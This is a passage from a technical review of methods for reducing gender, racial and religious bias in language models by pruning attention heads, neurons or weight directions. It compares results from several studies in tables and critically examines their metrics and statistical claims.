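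A head's $z_{\mathrm{ppl}}$ is negative if removing the head raises perplexity. FASP protects the heads with the lowest $z_{\mathrm{ppl}}$, ranks the others by $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ and removes the highest-ranked. Protecting 30% of the heads worked best in five of six models. In Llama-2-7B, that is 307 of the 1,024 heads.

Pruning attention heads reduced gender bias by 19% in DistilGPT-2, 19.5% in GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% in two sizes of GPT-Neo, 23% in GPT-J and 8% in Llama 2. Protecting some heads from pruning helped limit perplexity. When Zayed and colleagues ranked heads by bias alone, bias usually fell further, but perplexity often rose beyond acceptable levels.

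In three small models, heads that increased gender bias also tended to increase bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation. Religion was an exception. In DistilGPT-2, removing the heads chosen for gender made religious bias slightly worse.

### Searching over sets of heads

FASP scores heads one at a time, although Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of several heads don't simply add up. Dasu and colleagues' Attention Pruning searches over whole sets of heads. Measuring one set on Llama-2-7B takes minutes, so they measured a random sample of 27,493 sets and trained two small networks on the results to predict bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads.

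These surrogate networks stand in for the language model during the search, which uses a method called simulated annealing. It starts from a random set, adds or drops one head at a time, and computes

$$\mathrm{cost} = \epsilon\cdot\text{predicted bias} + (1-\epsilon)\cdot\text{predicted perplexity}$$

with both predictions scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The search always accepts a step that lowers the cost. It accepts a step that raises the cost by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls over time, so it explores widely at first and then settles. The surrogates can score almost 3,000 sets a second, or about 32 million in a three-hour search.

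The team then removed the best set from the real model and measured the result. The table gives bias followed by perplexity.

| Model | Unpruned | FASP | Attention Pruning | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428; 65.3 | 0.310; 78.2 | 0.288; 74.9 | 0.333; 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402; 43.6 | 0.270; 58.1 | 0.255; 52.1 | 0.292; 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399; 35.6 | 0.221; 47.2 | 0.241; 41.9 | 0.168; 54 million |
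| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435; 17.4 | 0.339; 19.4 | 0.285; 18.5 | 0.406; 17.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.446; 11.7 | 0.288; 13.2 | 0.264; 13.2 | 0.379; 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400; 6.8 | 0.342; 6.8 | 0.316; 7.2 | 0.377; 9.5 |

Attention Pruning beat FASP on both bias and perplexity in four of the six models. The perplexity comparison is a little unfair to FASP, because Dasu and colleagues chose how many heads it removed to minimize bias, without considering perplexity.

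The lowest bias in the table came from removing a random set of heads, which destroyed GPT-Neo-125M. Dasu and colleagues note that meaningless text scores low on bias by default, so they also track perplexity. Milder damage could also lower the bias score. In GPT-2, the best random set lowered bias by 27%, compared with 33% for FASP, but raised perplexity slightly less. The case for choosing heads carefully is stronger in Llama-2-7B, where the best random set lowered bias by only 6% and raised perplexity more than either method.

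Another weakness of the bias score is that it would halve if pruning halved the toxicity of every continuation, even though the ratio between groups would not change. After pruning for gender bias, Dasu and colleagues found lower bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. This could be because the pruned heads contribute to several biases, or because toxicity fell overall.

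Searching over sets also takes a lot of compute. Measuring the random sets for Llama-2-7B and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU hours. The surrogate's typical error on bias was still about 0.07, nearly as large as the 0.084 improvement the search found. The final figures come from the pruned model itself, so this error doesn't invalidate them, but the search may have missed better sets. Applying the method to neurons would be much harder, because a surrogate for Llama-2-7B would need 352,256 inputs, about 13 times the number of sets the team measured.

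### Removing part of a head

Zeroing a head also deletes output that has nothing to do with gender. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tries a smaller cut, called ROBIN. It ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss responds to their attention weights on pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns. For each of the top 20 heads, it takes up to 400 pairs, subtracts the head's output on one sentence from its output on the other, and finds the four directions that account for most of these differences. If the rows of $V$ are those directions, the head's output $z$ becomes

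$$z' = z - V^\top V z$$

A head in these models has 64 output dimensions, so ROBIN removes four and keeps 60.

The table compares ROBIN with zeroing the top 20 heads. The gap is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. BERT and DistilBERT fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so their perplexities are approximate and can't be compared with those of the GPT-2 models.

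| Model | Gap: intact | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Perplexity: intact | Perplexity: heads zeroed | Perplexity: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

ROBIN narrowed the gap about as much as zeroing did in three of the four models, while raising perplexity far less. The two methods chose mostly the same heads, so the difference comes mainly from how much of each head they removed.

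It is less clear whether the models became fairer. Jahan used the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and warns that this may inflate the result. On StereoSet, which the repair did not use, the overall stereotype score moved further from 50% in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The gap can also shrink when a model becomes unsure of both pronouns. If their probabilities fall from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.06 and 0.03, the gap drops from 30 points to 3, but the model still prefers one pronoun two to one.

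ROBIN has an advantage over zeroing because it removes less. The same reasoning favors pruning neurons, since deleting one removes a single direction instead of four.

### Heads and neurons on the same prompts

*Breaking Down Bias* compares the two kinds of pruning directly, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its main prompts ask how much to offer a seller for something such as a chair or a car, and only the seller's name changes. The researchers used 64 names that people strongly associate with Black or white Americans and ran each prompt 100 times. They measured bias as a standardised mean difference,

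$$\mathrm{SMD} = \frac{\bar X_{\text{Black}} - \bar X_{\text{white}}}{s}$$

where the $\bar X$ terms are the average offers and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. The intact model averaged −0.59 over ten products, so it suggested lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names. The researchers had picked these products from 30 for their large gaps, so −0.59 overstates the typical bias.

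To choose what to remove, the researchers scored every unit on prompts with each group of names. They selected the units that ranked high for Black-associated names, then excluded those that also ranked high for white-associated names. The cutoffs for these two rankings were the top 40 and the top 5 for heads, and the top 40% and the top 35% for neurons.

They chose units in three ways. The first used the tested prompt itself. The second kept only units selected for all nine of the other products, and the third kept only those selected for all nine prompts about services, leisure activities and household finance.

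| Prompts used to choose units | SMD after removing neurons | SMD after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The tested prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons reduced bias more than removing heads in every case. When the units were chosen using other kinds of request, removing neurons still closed over a third of the gap, while removing heads closed almost none of it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that feed-forward blocks are poor targets for pruning, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

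In this study, "neurons" include units in the attention projections (the query, key and value matrices) as well as in the feed-forward matrices. But the researchers pruned a larger share of the feed-forward units, so most of the pruned units were in the feed-forward blocks. Nobody has repeated the test with feed-forward neurons alone.

The two localisation scores also measure different things. A head's score is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to the name. This shows how strongly the head attends to the name, but not what it adds to the residual stream. A head could attend strongly to a name and only copy its spelling. A neuron's score multiplies its activation by its output weights, so it reflects what the neuron contributes. Pruning neurons may have worked better because the method for scoring them was better.

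The cuts also differed in size. The neuron rule takes the top 40% of units minus the top 35%, so it always removes at least 5% of them, while the head method removes 35 to 40 of 1,024 heads, or under 4%. The neuron rule may also remove units that have nothing to do with race. If both groups of names produced identical rankings, it would still remove the units ranked between 35% and 40%. Pruning a random set of the same size would have been a useful control, especially since *Breaking Down Bias* tuned the thresholds partly by how well they reduced the gap.

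The same problem affects its conclusion that bias is largely specific to context. A unit had to appear in all nine sets to count as general, so the general sets were smaller than the prompt-specific ones. Pruning fewer units would usually have a weaker effect even if the bias were the same everywhere. The overlap between sets is more informative. Sets chosen for purchases shared 12% to 16% of their neurons with sets chosen for other requests. Two random sets that each held 5% of the neurons would share about 5% of their members, so the contexts seem to have something in common.

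The researchers checked for side effects only by testing whether answers were still numbers within the intact model's range, and at least 98% were. A model that suggested $500 for everything could pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that pruning didn't destabilise the model. The study shows that removing neurons can reduce a bias more than removing heads, but not that other abilities remain intact.

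### Zeroing a few dozen neurons

Martra and colleagues do test other abilities, and they remove only hidden neurons of feed-forward blocks. They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "The old neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided" and the same text with "young". Their localisation score for neuron $i$ is

$$B_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big|\bar a_i(p_1) - \bar a_i(p_2)\big|$$

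where $P$ is the set of pairs for one category, such as religion, and $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation over the tokens of a prompt. They zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, and ran similar tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a Spanish-English model.

The smallest Llama model kept an average of 99.49% of its original scores on five tests of language modelling, knowledge and reasoning. The paper's abstract gives this figure for cuts of "at most 40 neurons", but it comes from two cuts of five neurons and two of 20. Martra and colleagues didn't test abilities after removing 40.

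The percentage also slightly overstates how much performance the model kept, because the model started close to guessing on some tests. After five neurons chosen to reduce religious bias were removed, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 37.2% to 36.4%. The model kept 98% of its original score but lost about 6% of its lead over guessing. Accuracy on this test fell after all four cuts, but the drops were small enough to be noise.

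Even so, removing 20 neurons chosen to reduce age bias raised perplexity only from 11.99 to 12.12, whereas Qin and colleagues had quadrupled the perplexity of a model of the same size by removing ten. The choice of neurons seems to explain the difference, since a score that compares two similar texts tends not to select the critical neurons that spike on the first token of both.

The effect on bias was erratic. The table gives BBQ scores for religion, split by whether the question's context settles the answer (clear) or not (ambiguous).

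| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias on ambiguous questions | Bias on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered bias on ambiguous questions, but removing 40 raised it above its original level. The effect on generated text was also inconsistent. After Martra and colleagues removed five neurons chosen for race, in one continuation a police officer threatened to search a Black man instead of shooting him. But the same change made the model write that neighbours "started to hate" a Latino family, which it hadn't written before.

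Very few answers could account for the changes in these scores. On ambiguous questions, the BBQ score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions. BBQ has 600 such questions about religion, so the drop from 5.33% to 3.67% means the surplus of stereotyped answers fell from 32 to 22. Five answers changing from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped would be enough to produce that drop, and even the largest change, in Llama-3.2-3B, would take only about 14 such switches.

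Martra and colleagues conclude that the neurons regulate how the model expresses bias rather than store it. They point out that overall bias on ambiguous and clear questions moved in opposite directions in six of eight experiments on Llama-3.2-1B. But if the two were equally likely to move in the same or opposite directions, six or more of eight experiments would show opposite movement about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence.

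Martra and colleagues' explanation for the erratic results is more convincing. The score ignores sign, so neurons that promote a stereotype can score the same as neurons that suppress it. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2 on "Muslim" and 1 on "Christian", but one makes a violent continuation more likely and the other makes it less likely. Both score 1. Removing both may change little, and removing one could raise or lower bias. Martra and colleagues contrast their results with a study of BERT by Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons by how strongly they pushed the model towards the stereotyped answer. Removing one to three neurons per stereotype consistently made that answer less likely.

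They propose to correct the score by using prompts known in advance to be biased or neutral, so that the difference in activation has a sign. That may not be enough, because both neurons in the example respond more strongly to "Muslim" and would have the same sign. They differ in their output vectors, so a useful score has to measure how a neuron affects the answer as well as when it is active.

### The final layer and the claim of separate circuits

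The final layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and category that Martra and colleagues examined. In Llama-3.2-1B, it contained between 54% and 80% of the 200 highest-scoring neurons. Martra and colleagues conclude that demographic bias is located there, but the scores may be higher simply because the final layer has larger activations.

The score is the raw difference in a neuron's activity, not scaled by its usual activity. A neuron in an early layer that changes from 0.10 to 0.15 scores 0.05. A neuron in the final layer that changes from 2.0 to 2.1 scores 0.10 and ranks higher, although its relative change is a tenth as large. The peak appeared for every category and in both languages, as we would expect if the final layer reacts strongly to any change of wording. Using pairs that differ in a neutral word, such as "red" and "blue", would test this,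 as would dividing each neuron's score by its typical variation.

Large activations might also explain why removing the top-scoring neuron had so little effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, one final-layer neuron scored 32% higher for religion than any other neuron. Removing it barely changed the overall bias scores, and five of nine generated texts stayed identical. Martra and colleagues infer that other neurons compensated. But the removed neuron may never have contributed much, since the score leaves out the size of its output vector.

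They also argue that different biases use largely separate circuits. Their evidence is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of neurons that two sets share by the number in either set. For the top 1% of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the median overlap between two categories was 0.302 in English. The paper reads such values as meaning that at least two-thirds of each category's neurons are unique to it, which is a mistake. If two sets have equal size and share a fraction $s$ of their members, then

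$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}, \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

An overlap of 0.30 means that each set shares 46% of its neurons with the other. Across the Llama models, overlaps range from 0.204 to 0.324, which corresponds to sharing 34% to 49%. The categories overlap far more than chance would predict. Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would share only 1% of their members, and random sets would share about 16% even if every selected neuron were in the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B.

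Pruning to reduce one bias can change another. In Salamandra-2B, removing five neurons chosen for age bias moved the Spanish religion score from −9.72% to −14.81%, further towards anti-stereotyped answers.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that bias and general ability depend on separate circuits. The small cut did little damage, but that doesn't establish the claim, because removing twenty random neurons would probably have done no harm either. Qin and colleagues removed 100 at random from a model of the same size and barely changed its perplexity. To show that the circuits are separate, the cut would also have to reduce bias reliably, and by more than removing each of several random sets of neurons from the same layers does.

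The experiment does show that removing a few selected neurons need not destabilise a model. The obstacle was finding neurons whose removal lowers bias, and Alam's attempt with heads failed for the same reason.

### Bias as a side effect of pruning

Pruning that reduces a model's bias often reduces its general ability too. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, pruned the attention matrices of BERT to reduce gender bias. They attached a trainable score to each block of weights, kept the weights fixed, and removed blocks whose scores fell below a threshold. Training pushed the vectors for words such as "man" and "woman" towards being perpendicular to those for stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse".

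Pruned models that performed better also showed more bias. The intact model had a StereoSet score of 62.8% and averaged 79.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Versions with 58 to 93 of the 144 heads removed had StereoSet scores of 56.0% to 58.7% and GLUE averages of 71.3 to 74.3. When Joniak and Aizawa pruned smaller blocks of weights instead, StereoSet scores fell to between 49.1% and 56.0%, but GLUE averages also fell, to between 62.2 and 68.3. Most of those versions performed close to chance when judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

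Joniak and Aizawa call this a trade-off between performance and bias, but damage alone could produce the pattern, since guessing also gives 50% on StereoSet. Other measures sometimes still show bias. One version had a nearly neutral StereoSet score of 51.9%, but its association on one of the SEAT tests had risen from 0.22 to 0.95.

Compression can also make a model look more biased. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used the compression method Wanda to remove individual weights from three instruction-tuned models. They removed the same share from every attention and feed-forward matrix, which meant that about four-fifths of the weights removed from Mistral 7B were in feed-forward blocks. Because they pruned both parts together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

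The test used 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, where the right answer is always "unknown". Pruning half of Mistral's weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52, but raised its stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%, far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. At the same level of pruning, stereotyped answers stayed at 6.5% in Gemma-2-9B and fell from 14.9% to 14.4% in Phi-3.5-mini, the other two models tested.

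At 70%, stereotyped answers rose well above the unpruned level in all three models. Rath and Maliakkal call this a dramatic amplification of bias, but their figures also allow a different reading. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows what share of the answers that named a group were stereotyped.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers | "Unknown" answers | Stereotyped share when naming a group |
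|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 8.94 | 6.5% | 92.9% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 67.71 | 33.2% | 33.7% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 4.37 | 28.2% | 60.5% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 7.12 | 40.5% | 26.5% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0% | 4.44 | 14.9% | 79.8% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70% | 19.40 | 38.1% | 27.0% | 52% |

The heavily pruned models mostly stopped answering "unknown" and instead named a group, choosing between the groups almost at random. By BBQ's own bias score, all three became less biased, with Mistral's score falling from about 17% to 8%.

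Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at this level. They counted a question as biased if the model gave the stereotyped answer in at least one of five runs. A question answered by independent random guesses would count as biased 87% of the time, so the figure isn't evidence of new stereotypes. The Mistral result at 50% remains the best evidence that compression can amplify bias without an obvious loss of ability.

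Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, try to prevent such changes. They start from SparseGPT, a compression method that removes the weights a layer's output depends on least and adjusts the others to compensate. They feed each layer pairs of texts, such as a sentence about women drivers and the same sentence about men. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the layer's inputs for the two texts and $\Delta X$ is their difference, the method looks for pruned weights $\tilde W$ that minimise

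$$\frac12\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\lVert WX_i-\tilde WX_i\rVert^2 + \lVert W\Delta X-\tilde W\Delta X\rVert^2$$

The sum keeps the layer's output close to the original on both texts, and the last term keeps the difference between the two outputs close to the original. To see what this protects, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated. The importance of a weight $w$ on an input with values $x_0$ and $x_1$ is then

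$$\frac{w^2}{2}\big(x_0^2+x_1^2+2(x_0-x_1)^2\big)$$

If the input is 1 on both texts, the bracket equals 2 with or without the last term. If the input is 1.5 on one text and 0.5 on the other, the last term raises the bracket from 2.5 to 4.5. The method is therefore more likely to keep weights that respond to the demographic contrast, whereas Martra and colleagues delete the neurons that respond to it most.

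The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its weights removed. UnQover, like BBQ, contains questions that the context doesn't answer, and both columns show how often the model correctly declined to choose an answer.

| Method | Perplexity | UnQover | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 6.99 | 30.1% | 76.4% |
| Wanda | 8.10 | 42.0% | 68.2% |
| SparseGPT | 8.17 | 35.6% | 67.1% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 8.19 | 60.5% | 70.7% |

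Whether ordinary compression makes this model more biased depends on the test. With SparseGPT, the model declined to answer more often on UnQover but less often on BBQ. The new method improved on SparseGPT in both tests with almost no increase in perplexity, though its BBQ score was still below the unpruned model's. Gains in the other two models with detailed results were much smaller. On UnQover, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 70.6% with SparseGPT to 74.4% with the new method, and Vicuna-7B rose from 17.8% to 21.5%.

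The objective preserves the original model's behaviour, so it doesn't explain why Llama's UnQover score doubled. Some of the gain may come from using sentences about social groups as the sample text, regardless of the extra term. But if a model has to notice that a question depends on someone's group before it can decline to answer, the weights and neurons that respond to the group help keep it fair, and deleting them could make its answers more biased.

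## Changing a feed-forward block without deleting neurons

Martra and colleagues couldn't find neurons whose removal reliably lowered bias, perhaps because a bias doesn't correspond to individual neurons. If so, the difficulty comes from pruning by neuron, and other edits to the same blocks should work better.

### Removing a direction

Suppose $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the residual stream, and the aim is to stop a block from writing along it. Changing the output matrix does this:

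$$W_{\mathrm{down}} \to (I - uu^\top)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

The new output has no component along $u$ for any input, and its components at right angles to $u$ are unchanged. The matrix keeps its size, so the edited model takes no more compute to run. But other blocks and heads can still add a component along $u$, so an edit may have to cover several layers.

Multiplying by the projection on the other side, $W_{\mathrm{down}}(I - uu^\top)$, removes a pattern of neuron activations instead, where $u$ has one entry per neuron. In the earlier example with two neurons, projecting out $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged because the two are perpendicular. It shortens $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ to $(0.64, -0.48)$, 80% of its original length. By contrast, deleting neuron 1 damaged both $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ and removed $\mathbf{w}$.

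Deleting a neuron is itself a projection that removes the direction $u$ with a 1 for that neuron and a 0 for every other. Deletion works well only if the unwanted behaviour lies close to one neuron's direction.

Projection still harms any feature that overlaps with $u$. Random directions in a wide block barely overlap, but related features may overlap far more, and the losses add up when an edit removes many directions.

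### Projecting out gender

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* tests this kind of edit with a method called DAMA. It starts from prompts that mention a profession and could continue with "he" or "she", and records each block's neuron activations at the last token. Gradient descent then finds the block outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they", with a penalty for changing its predictions on unrelated text. A regression method, partial least squares, picks out the output directions that link the recorded activations most strongly to those gendered outputs. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the edit is

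$$W_{\mathrm{down}} \to \big(I - B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top\big)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

In LLaMA 7B, DAMA removes 256 of the 4,096 output directions from the blocks in layers 21 to 29.

To measure the result, the paper fits the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" to two human ratings of each profession:

$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

The rating $x_s$ measures a profession's gender stereotype, and $x_f$ measures its gender by definition. "Lifeguard" has a stereotype rating of 0.6 towards male and a factual rating of 0, while a word such as "waitress" is female by definition. The coefficients $a_s$ and $a_f$ show how strongly the model's output depends on each rating. The test used professions that DAMA hadn't seen.

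| Model | Stereotype coefficient $a_s$ | Factual coefficient $a_f$ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

In the 7B model, the stereotype effect vanished, perplexity rose by 11%, and scores on four question sets changed by at most one point. This large, targeted change to nine feed-forward blocks did not cause the kind of destabilisation that Hossain and colleagues warned about. In the 65B model, the stereotype effect fell by less and performance suffered more, with a loss of about six points on ARC-Easy.

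However, DAMA also removed most of the 7B model's knowledge of factual gender. In all four models, the percentage drop in the factual coefficient was at least four-fifths of the percentage drop in the stereotype coefficient. The method seems to remove gender information in general, not just the stereotype. Choosing directions instead of neurons doesn't prevent this, because stereotypical and factual gender appear to share directions.

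The effect was also weaker on other tests. In the 7B model, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped WinoBias sentences narrowed from 40.3 to 31.5 points, and the StereoSet score fell only from 71.9% to 69.3%. The paper compares DAMA with fine-tuning, which nearly doubled perplexity, but not with deleting neurons from the same blocks. The closest comparison is ROBIN's, where removing a few directions from each attention head did less damage than zeroing the head.

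### Cutting the weakest directions

DAMA needs examples of the behaviour to find its directions. A cruder approach uses only the weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^\top$$

where each piece reads the input along one direction $q_i$, writes along one direction $p_i$, and has a strength $\sigma_i$ called a singular value. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, keep the strongest pieces of a chosen matrix and delete the rest. They call the method LASER, and search over matrices, layers and the share of pieces to keep.

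In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, cutting a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. Perplexity on the model's training data rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix. The gains came mainly from cutting later feed-forward blocks, while cutting early ones did harm. Attention matrices could also be cut heavily without much harm, but the model gained little from this.

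Before the cut, GPT-J often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes these answers to simple associations, such as which words usually follow "in". Weakening these associations lets the model give the answer that fits the context. Stereotypes are also associations between words, so the same cut might weaken some of them, but LASER gives no way to choose which associations to remove.

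To suppress the recitation of memorised text, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, choose which weight directions to remove by their curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move along a direction. A direction used for only one memorised passage has high curvature on that passage and almost none elsewhere, so its average is low. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one text and zero on 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text averages 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore suppress recitation first.

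To estimate curvature, the team measured how the inputs to each matrix vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together, using about 20 million tokens. Each set of measurements gives directions with weights, $\mu_j$ for inputs and $\lambda_i$ for outputs. The matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which connects one input direction $j$ to one output direction $i$ and has estimated curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the highest-curvature pieces that together account for 60% of the total curvature and deletes the rest. The team applied it to the gate and up matrices of layers 23 to 25 in OLMo-2 7B.

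They compared it with singular-value truncation and with a trained mask that deletes individual feed-forward weights. The table shows how often the model reproduced text word for word.

| Edit | Training passages | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Trained mask on single weights | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
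| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

All three edits stopped the model from reciting most of the training passages. Only the two that remove directions also worked well on the quotes, which were not used to train the mask. This supports the view that the unit being deleted matters, although the mask also differs in how it chooses what to delete. Using curvature added little in this model, since plain truncation did about as well. It helped more in the 1-billion-parameter version, which still recited 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature-based edit and 39.6% after truncation.

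The edit damaged some abilities much more than others. Logical reasoning scores stayed at 95% to 106% of the original, while scores on factual questions without a source text fell to between 74% and 86%, and maths scores fell to between 66% and 74%. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the intact model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and rarer facts rely on narrowly used directions, much as memorised passages do.

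### Learned features, many of which are neurons

Another approach is to learn better units from the model's activations. A transcoder is a second network that predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, using many more units than the block has neurons but activating only a few at a time. Researchers call these units features. To edit one, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, they compute the feature activations $z$, change the chosen ones to get $z'$, and add

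$$\Delta = W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$$

to the block's real output, where the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the features' output vectors.

Anything the transcoder fails to capture stays in the block's output and can be enough to preserve a behaviour. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active features left the model's output unchanged. It attributes this partly to information the transcoder did not capture.

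For gender, the best-known test is SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues. A classifier is trained to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession could be inferred from gender. Researchers then inspect the features behind its predictions and remove those unrelated to profession, such as one that detects "he". *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found that removing neurons worked less well, and suggests polysemanticity as the likely reason. Marks and colleagues had favored the neuron method by selecting neurons for their effect on gender predictions in balanced data. But their "neurons" include coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs, so the comparison isn't specific to hidden neurons.

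Newer evidence is more favorable to hidden neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It counts a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Such features were a minority of each transcoder's dictionary but accounted for about half or more of the feature activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, that share rose from 57.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 82.8% in the largest, 27-billion-parameter model.

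Neuron features also seem to be the most reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different random starting points, about 9,800 of 32,000 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Many of the others had barely moved from their random starting values. The researchers also built a simplified Gemma model that kept only each block's most active neurons and added a trained linear correction to the block's output. This model matched the original's next-token predictions more closely than a version built from transcoders.

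These results weaken the case against treating neurons as units, at least in late layers. But a neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, mostly when the neuron is strongly active. The neuron's weaker activations are more polysemantic, and deleting the neuron removes those too. Shabalin and Piotrowski also treat each gated neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, so deleting the neuron removes both even if only one contributes to the unwanted behaviour.

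Some concepts don't correspond to a single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder's cleaner "red" features combine two to four neurons each. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Arithmetic fits individual neurons much better. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing the matching transcoder features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. It isn't clear whether a social bias would fit individual neurons well, as addition does, or poorly, as "red" does.

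Most feature edits last only while the extra network runs alongside the model. *CRISP* (2025) makes them permanent by training the model to suppress selected features, but those features come from the residual stream rather than feed-forward blocks.

### Masks that act during generation

A neuron that contributes to a biased answer in one conversation may carry useful information in another. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, therefore weaken units temporarily. At each turn of a conversation, another language model rates how biased the exchange is, which gives a score $S_t$. A gradient method finds the units that contributed most, both in the current turn and in earlier ones. A probe then estimates how persistently the model retains the biased idea, which gives a second score, $C_t$. The method multiplies the selected activations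 by

$$g = \sigma(\alpha S_t + \beta C_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.8$.

On BBQ questions about religion, the mask reduced Mistral's bias score from 53.1 to 21.2, compared with 32.7 for permanent neuron pruning. On questions about gender, permanent pruning gave the lower score, 21.5 compared with 26.4 for the mask. Side effects differed more. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 0.93 for retained knowledge and 0.90 for coherence, while permanently zeroing the selected units scored 0.61 and 0.65.

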